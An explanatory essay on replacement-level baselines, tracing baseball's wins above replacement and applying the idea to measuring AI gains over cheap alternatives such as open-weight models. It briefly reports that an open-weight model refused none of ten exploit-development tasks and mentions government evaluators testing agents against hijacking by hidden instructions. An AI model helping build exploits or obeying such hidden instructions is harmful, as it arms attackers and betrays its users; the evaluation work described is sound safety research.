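# Baselines for measuring AI capability gains against cheap alternatives

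## What a replacement-level baseline is

A baseline is a result that an evaluator compares with a system's own result in order to judge it. AI models get most of their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and these scores are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right. If they are yes-or-no questions, that is a modest result, because tossing a coin would get 50%. If a free program already gets 69%, the new model adds almost nothing for anyone who has that program. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts baselines among the basic elements of measurement because, without them, researchers can't tell whether an improvement is meaningful or how large it is.

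Evaluators have several references to choose from, and they answer different questions.

- Chance is the score of a random guesser, for example 25% on a test with four options per question.
- The average system is the mean score of comparable systems, and it places a model within its field.
- The best system is the record so far, and it is the right reference for asking whether the frontier has moved.
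- A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.
- The developer's previous model gives the progress of one company, whatever its rivals sell.
- The cheap alternative is any tool, model, method or person that a given user could use instead, at or below a stated cost.

Only a baseline set by the cheap alternative is directly relevant to what a user gains by having the system. Baseball analysts call this kind of baseline "replacement level", meaning the performance obtainable from a readily available alternative at minimal cost. They have argued for more than forty years about how to set it.

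### Why a total is not enough

A baseball team scores a run each time one of its batters gets around all four bases, and the team with more runs wins. Each batter's turn, called a plate appearance, either helps the team towards a run or uses up an out, and a team normally gets only 27 outs in a game.

Walk Like Sabermetrician's *Tripod* (2020), a blog essay on sabermetrics (the statistical study of baseball), starts by comparing two batters from the 2003 season. By a standard estimate, Randall Simon created 68 runs and Ivan Rodriguez 69, but Simon made 338 outs and Rodriguez made 284. Runs per out would separate the two, but it doesn't measure total production. The rate is the same for a batter with 20 runs in 100 outs and a batter with 100 runs in 500 outs.

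Subtracting a baseline deals with both difficulties. Suppose, for illustration, that another available batter would produce 0.15 runs per out. Over Simon's 338 outs, that batter would have produced about 51 runs, so Simon's gain over the baseline is 17 runs. Rodriguez's gain is 26, and the two batters with equal rates have gains of 5 and 25.

A player's value then depends on which other batter he is compared with. The essay gives the example of a hypothetical player who bats 500 times, makes 499 outs and draws one walk. The walk is a contribution in absolute terms, but no team has a reason to pay him, since it could find someone far better at the minimum salary.

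### From Bill James to wins above replacement

The idea goes back at least to Bill James, whose annual *Baseball Abstracts* popularized sabermetrics in the 1980s. Brandon's *A Brief Incomplete History of Replacement Level* traces it through the yearly editions. In 1982 James ranked players by estimated winning percentage, written as a three-digit decimal, and filled in part-time players' missing games at .333. In 1983 he named the concept and set it at .400. He then asked how likely a .400 player would be to match a given record by luck. Sixto Lezcano's estimated record over two years was 17 wins and 8 losses. A .400 player would win at least 17 of 25 games about 0.4% of the time, so Lezcano's record was strong evidence that he was better than a replacement.

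A year later James lowered the level to .350, saying that this was about replacement level. Tangotiger's wiki page *Replacement Level* says instead that he lowered it because too many players were falling below .400. By 1987 James was calculating how many runs better than a replacement a pitcher was and converting those runs into wins.

Keith Woolner posted a specific formula, Value Over Replacement Player (VORP), to an internet newsgroup in October 1995. It set the replacement batter 0.035 below the average for his fielding position on each of three standard batting rates. VORP counts runs over a season, so a player who keeps playing well keeps adding to it. The website Baseball Prospectus adopted VORP and later extended it to measure wins. The current public versions follow a model that Tom Tango published in 2008. The statistics website FanGraphs adopted that model in December 2008, and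 Baseball-Reference added its own version in 2010.

Wins above replacement (WAR) covers batting, baserunning, fielding and pitching, with an adjustment for how demanding a player's fielding position is. Tango's replacement is a player whom a team can sign for the minimum salary or get in a trade for next to nothing. In practice these are veterans who fail to win a place in spring training and go looking for a job on someone's bench. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* gives the calculation in two steps:

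runs above replacement = (player − average) + (average − replacement)

Average performance is only an intermediate reference point, used because it is easy to compute, and it cancels out of the final figure. If a regular is worth 20 runs more than an average player over a season, and a replacement with the same playing time would have been worth 20 runs less than average, the regular is 40 runs above replacement. At about ten runs per win, he is worth 4 wins above replacement (WAR).

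### The arithmetic of a season

Major League Baseball has 30 teams, each playing 162 games. Every game has one winner and one loser, so the league's winning percentage is always .500. Both websites now put a team of replacements at .294. On Baseball-Reference's blog sean (2013), in *Adjustment to WAR Replacement Level*, gives the resulting sum:

30 × 162 × (.500 − .294) ≈ 1,000

All the players in the league together earn about 33 wins above replacement (WAR) per team in a season. A team made up entirely of replacement-level players, with a total WAR of zero, would win about 48 of its 162 games against ordinary opposition. For comparison, the 2012 Houston team, which was very bad, won 55.

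The ten-to-one exchange rate between runs and wins is a convention too, though Baumer, Jensen and Matthews (2013), in *openWAR*, show where it comes from. A formula of James's estimates a team's share of wins from the runs it scores (S) and the runs it allows (A):

share of wins = 1 / (1 + (A/S)^p)

The exponent p was 2 in James's original, and later fits put it at 1.83 or 1.86. An average team scores as many runs as it allows. If both totals are r, the slope of the formula is p/(4r), which is the rise in the share of wins from one extra run. Over 162 games, one run therefore adds 162p/(4r) wins, so a win takes 2r/(81p) runs. With p at 1.86 and r at 761, the average season total after the league grew to 30 teams, that is 10.1 runs per win, so ten is a fair round number for modern baseball. With James's exponent and the lower scoring average of the whole period since 1901, it is 8.8.

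### Why not simply use the average?

Unlike the average, replacement level is not well defined. The main argument for using it is that it gives credit for playing time. An exactly average player scores zero against the average whether he plays the whole season, half of it or not at all. Against replacement level, he earns 2 wins for a full season and 1 for half. James wrote in 1984 that a .500 player "in baseball has value", and he did not want a method that rated a pitcher with 2 wins and 1 loss above one with 11 and 11.

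An average baseline can rank a worse player above a better one when both are below average. FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* compares two batters from 2012. Zack Cozart, a regular for Cincinnati, finished 8.1 runs below average in 600 plate appearances. Danny Worth, a reserve for Detroit, batted worse but had only 90 plate appearances, so he finished 2.9 runs below average and ranks above Cozart.

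Average players are also fairly rare, and a team that wants one has to spend money on salary or give something up in a trade to get him. When a regular gets hurt, the substitute is usually a good deal worse than average, so average is the wrong estimate of what the team would have had without the regular.

Pete Palmer, who created the best-known rating that uses an average baseline, made a serious case against replacement level, which Walk Like a Sabermetrician reprints at length. He argued that all regular players look like winners when measured against replacement level, yet a team of players who are each slightly better than replacement would lose more games than it won, even though every player had a positive rating. In his view, someone who wants to know which players are pushing their team towards a winning season should measure from .500, the level at which a team wins half its games.

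Palmer's baseline is right for testing whether a player is better than the opposition, but replacement level tests what the team would lose without that player. FanGraphs concedes that an average baseline makes sense for judging whether a part-time player has done enough with his chances to get more. For measuring the value of having a player at all, replacement level seems clearly better.

### The agreement of 2013

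For some years Baseball-Reference and FanGraphs published different numbers under the same name, partly because they used different replacement levels. Baseball-Reference used .320, which left 875 wins to divide among players. FanGraphs used a lower level, which Baseball-Reference reported as .260 and FanGraphs as .265. At .260 there are 1,166 wins to divide, a third more from the same games.

The pitcher Jack Morris had a career WAR of 56.9 on one site and 39.3 on the other, and an ESPN columnist used the gap to cast doubt on the whole statistic. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* attributed the gap to the baseline, since both sites rated Morris's pitching three or four per cent better than average. But the baseline explained only about half of it. sean reported that the difference for Morris fell from 20 wins to 9 after the change, and that the remainder came from real disagreements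 about method.

In March 2013 the sites settled on a .294 winning percentage, or 1,000 wins above replacement across the league in a full season. Part of the support for that number is empirical. FanGraphs had found that 24 batters whom teams had recently picked up for almost nothing totaled almost exactly zero WAR over two seasons and more than 10,000 plate appearances. It also checked long careers, because teams would not keep employing a player for ten years if they could replace him for free. Of 628 players with at least 6,000 plate appearances, 627 were above zero at the new level, and the other, Alfredo Griffin, had −1.0 WAR for his career.

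Neither check shows that .294 in particular is the right level. The 24 cheap batters came to zero on FanGraphs' old scale, which set replacement level lower, so they fall a little below zero on the new one. Testing the level against long careers is circular if analysts choose it so that long careers come out positive, which was one of Baseball-Reference's stated reasons for lowering its own level. The Hardball Times' *The right replacement level* raised this objection just before the agreement. WAR estimates contain errors, and some players do survive on reputation, so we should expect a few long careers to fall below replacement.

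The evidence only narrows the replacement level to a range, and FanGraphs described the two old levels as the opposite ends of what anyone could defend. The sites picked a round number within that range, close to the 1,009 wins in Tango's original model, because they valued agreement more than their own preferences. Moving the level adds or removes value in proportion to playing time, however well someone played, so it changes comparisons between long and short careers but not between players with equal playing time. Luis Aparicio, who came to the plate 11,230 times, lost 14.2 wins on FanGraphs when the level changed.

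### openWAR: a defined pool and a margin of error

Baumer and colleagues call the .294 level ad hoc. Their openWAR, a version of WAR with public data and code, derives the replacement level from a pool of actual players. Thirty teams with 25 places each have 750 major leaguers on any given day, typically 13 position players and 12 pitchers per team. openWAR therefore counts the 390 position players with the most plate appearances and the 360 pitchers who faced the most batters as major leaguers, and everyone else who played that year as a replacement. In 2012, 534 of the 1,284 players were replacements.

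The paper then assigns each player a "replacement-level shadow", which is the pool's average performance multiplied by the player's number of plate appearances or batters faced. His WAR is the difference between his runs and his shadow's, divided by ten.

openWAR sets no target for total wins above replacement, and its totals were 1,166 in 2012 and 1,173 in 2013. Baumer and colleagues think this stability may be meaningful. The totals imply a winning percentage of about .260 for a replacement-level team, close to the level FanGraphs was abandoning. But this definition also depends on conventions. A star who misses most of a season through injury counts as a replacement player, and the paper shows that enlarging the replacement pool lowers the total to 1,000.

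openWAR's more lasting contribution is probably its margin of error, which the other versions did not publish. The paper simulates 3,500 new seasons by drawing at random from all of a season's plate appearances, allowing repeats, and recalculates every player's WAR each time. In 2012 Mike Trout and Miguel Cabrera were rivals for the American League's Most Valuable Player award. The two websites had Trout ahead by more than three wins, and many analysts thought the matter was settled. openWAR has him ahead by about one win, with 95% of his simulated seasons between 5.8 and 11.3 wins and 95% of Cabrera's between 4.3 and 10.5. Cabrera came out ahead in nearly 32% of the simulations. Baseball-Reference similarly advises readers not to treat a gap of less than one or two wins in a season as definitive. The simulated spread reflects luck in the outcomes of individual plays, not the additional uncertainty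 about where to set replacement level.

### Four choices

Anyone who builds a baseline of this kind, in baseball or elsewhere, has to fix four things.

A replacement-level baseline depends on which players count as available alternatives. In 2002 Woolner measured all the players who were not regular starters and found that they performed at about 80% of the league average. Walk Like a Sabermetrician objects that this group mixes good reserves, whom their teams would not give away, with players anyone could have. Availability also varies by team. The Hardball Times points out that for a couple of decades the first player to miss the New York Yankees' roster was much better than his counterpart at a poor club.

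A replacement-level baseline also depends on the cost limit. In baseball, a convenient limit is the minimum salary, with almost nothing given up in trade. A higher limit lets better players into the pool, which raises the baseline and shrinks everyone's gain over it.

The baseline also needs a unit of value. WAR uses wins because teams want wins, which requires a conversion rate from runs to wins. The unit has to be explicit even when the numbers look alike. James's .350 described one player's batting on a team with an average defence, while .294 describes a whole team. A team at .300 in both batting and defence would win only about 15% of its games.

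The last choice is the date. A club that loses a player today must replace him with whoever is available this week, but it can find someone better over the following years. Some analysts therefore let the baseline rise with time. Tango modelled the rise on newly founded teams, which start with roughly the players nobody else wanted and take eight years on average to reach .500. He compares a player's first season with a .350 replacement, his second with perhaps a .365 replacement, and so on upwards. Critics answer that a club can keep its current player and still develop a successor, whom it could trade or use elsewhere. Still, the effect is large. An average player worth two wins a year against the substitutes available in his first season is worth nothing against the .500 player the club would eventually have found under this model.

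## Choosing the cheap alternative for an AI system

Baseball clubs all hire from the same labour market, so one replacement level serves all of them fairly well. But a bank, a student and a criminal gang can all use the same AI model, and each would turn to something different if that model did not exist. An evaluator who wants a replacement-level baseline for an AI system therefore has to start by choosing a particular user. The evaluator then lists what this user could use instead, sets a cost limit and a date, and decides how much effort to put into making each alternative perform well.

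### The user and the options within reach

Some models can help people break into computers. A security company can buy access to the strongest closed models, which are available only through a service the developer controls. A criminal can try to buy the same access, but the developer can filter his requests and ban his account. He may do better with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

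*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an idea of how much the choice of baseline matters. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but CAISI ran GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that the public version has. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-development tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. An anonymous attacker has to choose between GLM-5.2 and the public GPT-5.5, so 40.7% is the wrong baseline for him.

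Legitimate users face limits too. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can't count a hosted assistant among its alternatives, though it could run an open-weight model on its own servers.

### The baseline as a formula

For task category k, date t and cost limit c, the baseline is the best performance among the available alternatives that cost at most c:

B(k, t, c) = max P(a, k), over all a in A(t) with C(a, k) ≤ c

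A(t) is the set of alternatives available to the user on date t. P(a, k) is how well alternative a performs on tasks in category k, and C(a, k) is the cost of using it on those tasks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, illustrates how much prices can differ between models. AISI had several models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

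Suppose these four are the only alternatives. With a limit of $10 a run, the baseline is V4 Pro. At $50 it rises to GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. At $100 the baseline is Opus 4.6, because GLM-5.2 matched it only up to step 11 and then stopped making progress.

Raising the cost limit can never lower this baseline, because every alternative that was affordable before still is. The baseline also usually rises over time as new models come out and prices fall, but it can drop if a company withdraws a closed model or charges more for it. Copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation whatever the developer does.

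An "alternative" in the formula is a whole way of doing the task, including the settings and the number of attempts. Trying again is often the cheapest improvement. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. In practice attempts are rarely independent, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. The user must also be able to recognize a success. Where both conditions roughly hold, as when a program either passes its tests or fails them, five tries with a cheap model belong in the pool of alternatives.

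Cost per success is a better unit for the cost limit than price per token, because token prices alone don't show which model will be cheaper for a given task. To find US models to compare with V4 Pro on cost, CAISI dropped those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It cost $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, against $1.74 and $3.48 for V4 Pro. At those prices, GPT-5.4 mini should be cheaper for summarizing a long document and V4 Pro for writing one. On the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared total expense, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

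### The best alternative or the average one?

Baseball's practice is closer to an average: openWAR, for example, uses the average performance of its replacement pool. The corresponding formula for AI takes the same n affordable alternatives and averages them:

M(k, t, c) = (1/n) × the sum of P(a, k)

The best affordable alternative seems a better default for AI than an average of the cheap ones. Baseball clubs have good reasons to average over cheap players, because they can't know which one is about to have a good year, and once one club has signed him the other 29 can't have him. Neither reason applies well to software. A million people can use the same model at once, and benchmark scores, though flawed, give them some idea of which model is best before they pay for it.

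The measured gain depends heavily on whether the baseline is the best alternative or the average of the alternatives. In PortBench, a non-public CAISI test, a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI reports scores of 41% for GPT-5.4 mini, 44% for V4 Pro and 60% for Opus 4.6. If those three are a user's alternatives, the best score is 60% and the average is 48%. GPT-5.5 scores 78%, which is 18 points above the best and 30 above the average.

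To measure what a new AI system would add for a determined adversary, an evaluator needs to compare it with the best cheap alternative, because the adversary can try several models, keep whichever works, and has reason to go on looking. An ordinary buyer who wants help with a tax form will probably use whatever assistant is already on their phone, at its default settings, and never learn that a cheaper one does better. To estimate what a new product would do for such buyers, the evaluator needs to compare it with the typical alternative.

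A plain average is a bad estimate of the typical alternative because adding a useless model to the pool lowers the average. Many weak models are free to download, and averaging over all of them would make almost any new system look impressive. Weighting each alternative by its number of users solves this, if usage figures exist.

Using the highest of several scores as the baseline also tends to set it too high, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on its own sample of 100 tasks. The typical error in each score is 5 points, and the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, which is 8 points too high. Testing all ten on the same tasks shrinks the bias, since they then share some of the luck. Picking the best alternative on one set of tasks and measuring it on another removes more of the bias. CAISI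 does this when it tests models against hijacking (hidden instructions that take over an AI agent), selecting the strongest attack on a development set and reporting that attack's success rate on a separate test set.

### Older software, smaller models and open weights

Someone without an AI model would use web search and older software, so these tools give a pre-AI baseline. This baseline is getting harder to measure cleanly because ordinary tools now contain AI. Google's search page has an AI Mode, so "web search" in 2026 can include a language model unless the evaluator blocks it.

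Older software can still be a strong alternative for a specialized task. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) describes well-implemented statistical forecasting methods as cheap, fast and easy to explain. A time-series foundation model is a single large model, trained in advance on many data series, that can forecast a new series without further fitting. Hyndman, a co-author of a standard forecasting textbook, accepts that this is convenient for organisations with no statisticians, but he does not think such models have yet proved more accurate in general.

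A smaller or earlier model from the same company is easy to test and often cheap, but how well it substitutes for the system being evaluated depends heavily on the task. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.4 mini scored 87% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a set of hard computer-security puzzles, GPT-5.4 mini scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

For most evaluations, an open-weight model is probably the best cheap alternative. Nobody can alter or withdraw a downloaded copy, so another evaluator can repeat the measurement years later. But it isn't free to run. CAISI needed cloud servers with Nvidia's data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, and a user without such servers has to rent them or pay a hosting company. Someone using only a home computer has to accept an older standard of performance. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research institute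 Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models (the most capable of their day) within a year or less.

### Wins above Claude

For much office work, the alternative people have in mind is a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, connected to their own files and tools. In *WAC*, Benn Stancil (2026) proposes judging AI products against this alternative. He adapts the name of baseball's WAR (wins above replacement) to wins above Claude and its rivals, which he abbreviates to C*. The maker of a coding agent would compare it with Claude Code connected to the customer's project tracker, and the maker of an automated data analyst would compare it with OpenAI's Codex connected to the customer's messages and databases.

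Stancil's company had built a benchmark for data analysis the year before, and he found that nobody cared about the scores. People wanted to know whether a product beat the system they had put together themselves over the previous two weeks.

Stancil compares testing AI agents to interviewing job candidates. Employers used to give candidates logic puzzles, until a senior Google manager admitted that these predicted nothing about performance at work. The software company Linear now ends its hiring process with a paid trial of two to five days, in which the candidate works on a real project with access to internal tools. AI agents also have memories and access to internal tools, so Stancil doubts that a fixed test can measure their work any better than logic puzzles measured an employee's.

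That leads to a difficulty Stancil does not solve. A tool can be useful in one company and useless in another because of context, such as each company's documents, habits and particular problems. A benchmark can't account for that context because it has to be the same for everybody. He suggests that we may stop benchmarking AI products, much as we don't benchmark employees.

This seems too pessimistic, because the procedure can be standardized even if the context can't. Each of fifty companies could take 20 of its own past tasks, give the product and the general assistant the same documents and tools, and have staff grade the results without knowing which system produced them. The raw scores would mean little outside each company, but the product's gains over the general assistant would be more informative, and a buyer could learn from their spread across the fifty companies how much they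 depend on context. This trial would cost far more than running a benchmark, which is presumably why vendors don't offer it.

WAC also has no equivalent of the win, because a law firm and a software company have no common unit of output. A home-made system that took a skilled employee two weeks to build is far from minimal cost, so the formula should admit it only if the limit c covers that labour. If the limit is low, the right comparison is an assistant that someone connected in an afternoon.

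### How fast the level moves

A product's WAC falls whenever the general assistants improve, even if the product stays the same. The record of open-weight models gives some idea of the speed. Evaluators usually express it as a lag:

lag = today's date − the date when a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model

Since January 2026 this lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks. Eight points is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) to its GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The index also shows how quickly a fixed model's lead shrinks. When GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, it scored 156.1, and the best open-weight model in Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2. On April 20 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. In less than seven weeks, GPT-5.4's gain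 over this baseline had dropped from 7.9 points to 4.5. The margins of error are wide (148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6), so the exact figures are not very reliable.

The newest estimate is that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Estimates from the past year vary a good deal.

| Published | Evaluator | Tasks | Open-weight lag |
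|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | five domains | about 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general index | 4 months, average since January |
| July 2026 | CAISI | general | about 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | cyber | about 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| July 2026 | AISI | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
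| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cyber | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| December 2026 | Raschka | frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, but on the long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The two comparisons give a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch's October figure for cyber tasks suggests that the lag may not have kept shrinking.

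The difference between one set of benchmarks and another can be larger still. To estimate a lag, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that the model's chance of success is as close as possible to

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then compares the open-weight model with earlier US models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI used its own suite, which it had fixed in advance and which includes non-public tests, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. AISI put the same model five months behind on its shorter cyber tasks. These estimates for a single model differ so much that a change of a month or two between reports by different evaluators probably means nothing.

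Extrapolating the trend is even riskier. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extended a straight line through the lag on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

These lags give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match, which is what an evaluator needs for a baseline today. They don't show how long open-weight models will take to match the current frontier. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The lag might also grow. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag, then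 three to six months, could reach as many as nine. Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, were losing access to rented chips, and US companies were making it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

### How much effort the alternative gets

A baseline can have the right user, cost limit and date and still be too low because little effort went into it. Hyndman, citing a 2024 critique by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir, says this has happened repeatedly with time-series foundation models. Bergmeir checked the reported results and found many much less impressive than claimed. Some papers left out the statistical methods or reported them selectively. Others tuned them poorly, or took a method that works well because it averages several models and tested it without the averaging.

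Suppose a new model's forecasts are off by 10% on average, a badly tuned statistical method's by 14%, and a well-tuned combination's by 10.5%. The new model's gain is 4 percentage points over the badly tuned method and half a point over the well-tuned combination. Hyndman's rule is to give the older method the same advantages it had in the studies that made its reputation. He also wants organisations to test on their own data by "rolling origin", forecasting from a series of past dates using only what was known on each date.

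Language models are also sensitive to setup. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which mostly specifies the answer format. An evaluator who left out the prompt would have set a lower baseline without noticing. To guard against such mistakes, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and says it probably underestimates them slightly as a result.

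Again, the right amount of effort depends on the user. A determined adversary will spend weeks on prompts and settings, so his baseline should include weeks of work, while a casual buyer's should use the defaults. In either case, the evaluator should report the conditions under which each alternative ran. Carro and colleagues list these as the means of access, settings, tools, computing hardware and budget per query.

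Effort can't correct for leakage, which occurs when a model's training data includes test data. Hyndman cites a 2025 survey of 401 datasets used across 22 time-series foundation models, which found that only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models. A classical method fitted to one series at a time doesn't benefit from leakage, so leakage exaggerates the new model's gain over it. When the baseline is itself a large pre-trained model, leakage can instead make the gain look too small. If developers of open-weight models train on public benchmarks more heavily than developers of closed models do, an evaluator who relies on those benchmarks will set the baseline too high and underestimate what the closed model adds.

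## Calculating the gain over a baseline

An evaluator can compare a new system's score with the baseline's in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about where the system improved most. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 20% to 40% on task A, finding flaws in unfamiliar software, and from 80% to 95% on task B, sorting customers' emails. In the formulas below, s is the system's success rate and b is the baseline's, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

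| Measure | Formula | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | s − b | 20 | 15 |
| Ratio | s / b | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | (s − b) / (1 − b) | 25% | 75% |
| Odds ratio | [s / (1 − s)] / [b / (1 − b)] | 2.67 | 4.75 |

The model improved more on task A when measured by the difference or the ratio, and more on task B when measured by the errors removed or the odds. All four figures are correct, but they matter to different users.

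### What each measure means for a user

The difference in percentage points is the number of extra successes per 100 attempts. It suits a user who values every success equally, and it assumes that a one-point gain is worth as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Wins above replacement is this kind of measure.

The ratio of success rates is useful to someone who can keep trying until an attempt works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the average number needed is 1/s, so it falls from 5 to 2.5 on task A and from 1.25 to about 1.05 on task B. But which task shows the larger gain depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Failures per 100 attempts fall by a quarter on task A, from 80 to 60, and by three quarters on task B, from 20 to 5, so by this measure task B shows the larger gain. A ratio also needs a meaningful zero. On a test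 with four options per question, a rise from 30% to 35% is a ratio of 1.17, but guessing scores 25% on average, so the margin over guessing doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points.

The share of errors removed matters most to the people who have to fix the errors. An employee who corrects wrongly sorted emails has 20 to fix in every 100 with the baseline and 5 with the new model. The share also matters for long jobs. If a job has ten independent steps like task B and all of them must succeed, the baseline finishes 11% of jobs and the new model finishes 60%. The measure assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, a flawless system would score only 97%, and the new model has removed 88% of the errors it could have removed, rather than 75%.

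Odds are the number of successes per failure. On task B they rise from 4 to 19. Counting failures instead of successes inverts the odds ratio, so the ranking of A and B stays the same. The odds ratio also fits CAISI's ability model, in which the odds of success are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the system's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one system's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ and leaves e raised to the difference in ability. An improvement that takes a system from 20% to 40% on a hard task should therefore take it from 80% to 91% on an easier one. If the model is right, task B's rise from 80% to 95% is a bigger improvement than that.

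The difference in points seems the best default for a replacement-level baseline, because it is closest to what a user gains. The evaluator should also publish s and b, because readers can calculate all the other measures from them, which they can't do from a ratio such as "twice as good" alone.

### Skill scores and human-normalized scores

Weather forecasters have long measured gain over a baseline with a skill score:

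skill = 1 − (the forecaster's error / the reference forecast's error)

The reference is a forecast anyone could make without effort, such as the historical average for the time of year or a forecast that tomorrow will be like today. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative number means worse. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day gives an average squared error of 0.21. Measured against that reference, a forecaster with an error of 0.14 has a skill of one third, because the error is one third smaller.

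If the error is the failure rate, the skill score equals the share of errors removed. For task A it is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. Unlike that share, the skill score also works when errors vary in size. However, it depends on the reference, and a weak reference inflates it. The forecasting model in the earlier example, which has a 10% error, has a skill of 29% against the badly tuned statistical method (14% error) but only 5% against the well-tuned combination (10.5% error).

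Video games pose a further difficulty because each has its own scoring scale and many have no practical maximum. Researchers who train programs to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, deal with this by using the human-normalized score:

(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

According to *GDI* (2021), the score dates from 2013 and became one of the field's most widely used measures after DQN, a learning program published in 2015, reached human level on many of the games. Researchers still use it with fixed reference scores, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists. In Breakout, a random player gets 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so a program with 300 points scores 1,036%. In Pong, the random player gets −20.7 and the human reference is 14.6, so a perfect 21–0 win scores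 only 118%.

The share of errors removed is a special case of a more general formula, which *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) gives as (score − base) / (reference − base). When the base is the baseline's score b and the reference is a perfect score of 1, the formula becomes (s − b) / (1 − b). The Atari version uses a random player's score as the base and a human's as the reference.

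Nobody who wants a game played well would settle for random button presses, so a human-normalized score is not a gain over a cheap alternative. For that, the earlier program has to enter the formula. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) describes a version that puts an older learning program, Double DQN, in the human's place, so that 100% means matching the older program. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures the gain directly:

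(new program − baseline program) / (the higher of baseline program and human − random player)

If a new program raises the Breakout score from 300 to 330, the human-normalized score rises by 104 percentage points. The formula above gives a gain of only 10%, because the baseline program was already far better than the human.

Human-normalized scores are also hard to average. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), DQN scored 7% on Asteroids and 1,707% on Boxing. Across the first twelve games in the paper's appendix, DQN's mean score is 346% and its median is 69%, so its average is far above human level even though it scored below human level on most of those games. *GDI* adds that the human reference score is far below the scores of the best human players, so calling a program superhuman for passing 100% is misleading.

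### Floors, ceilings and near-zero baselines

A baseline near the top of the scale leaves little room for a gain. Task B's score could have risen by 20 points at most, while task A's could have risen by 80. If the baseline scores 97%, a slightly better system and a much better one will both show a gain of three points or less.

Two systems that fail every task both score zero, even if one came much closer to succeeding. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a success on a task nobody expected a model to solve is very informative, but that the expected failure gives the evaluator almost no information.

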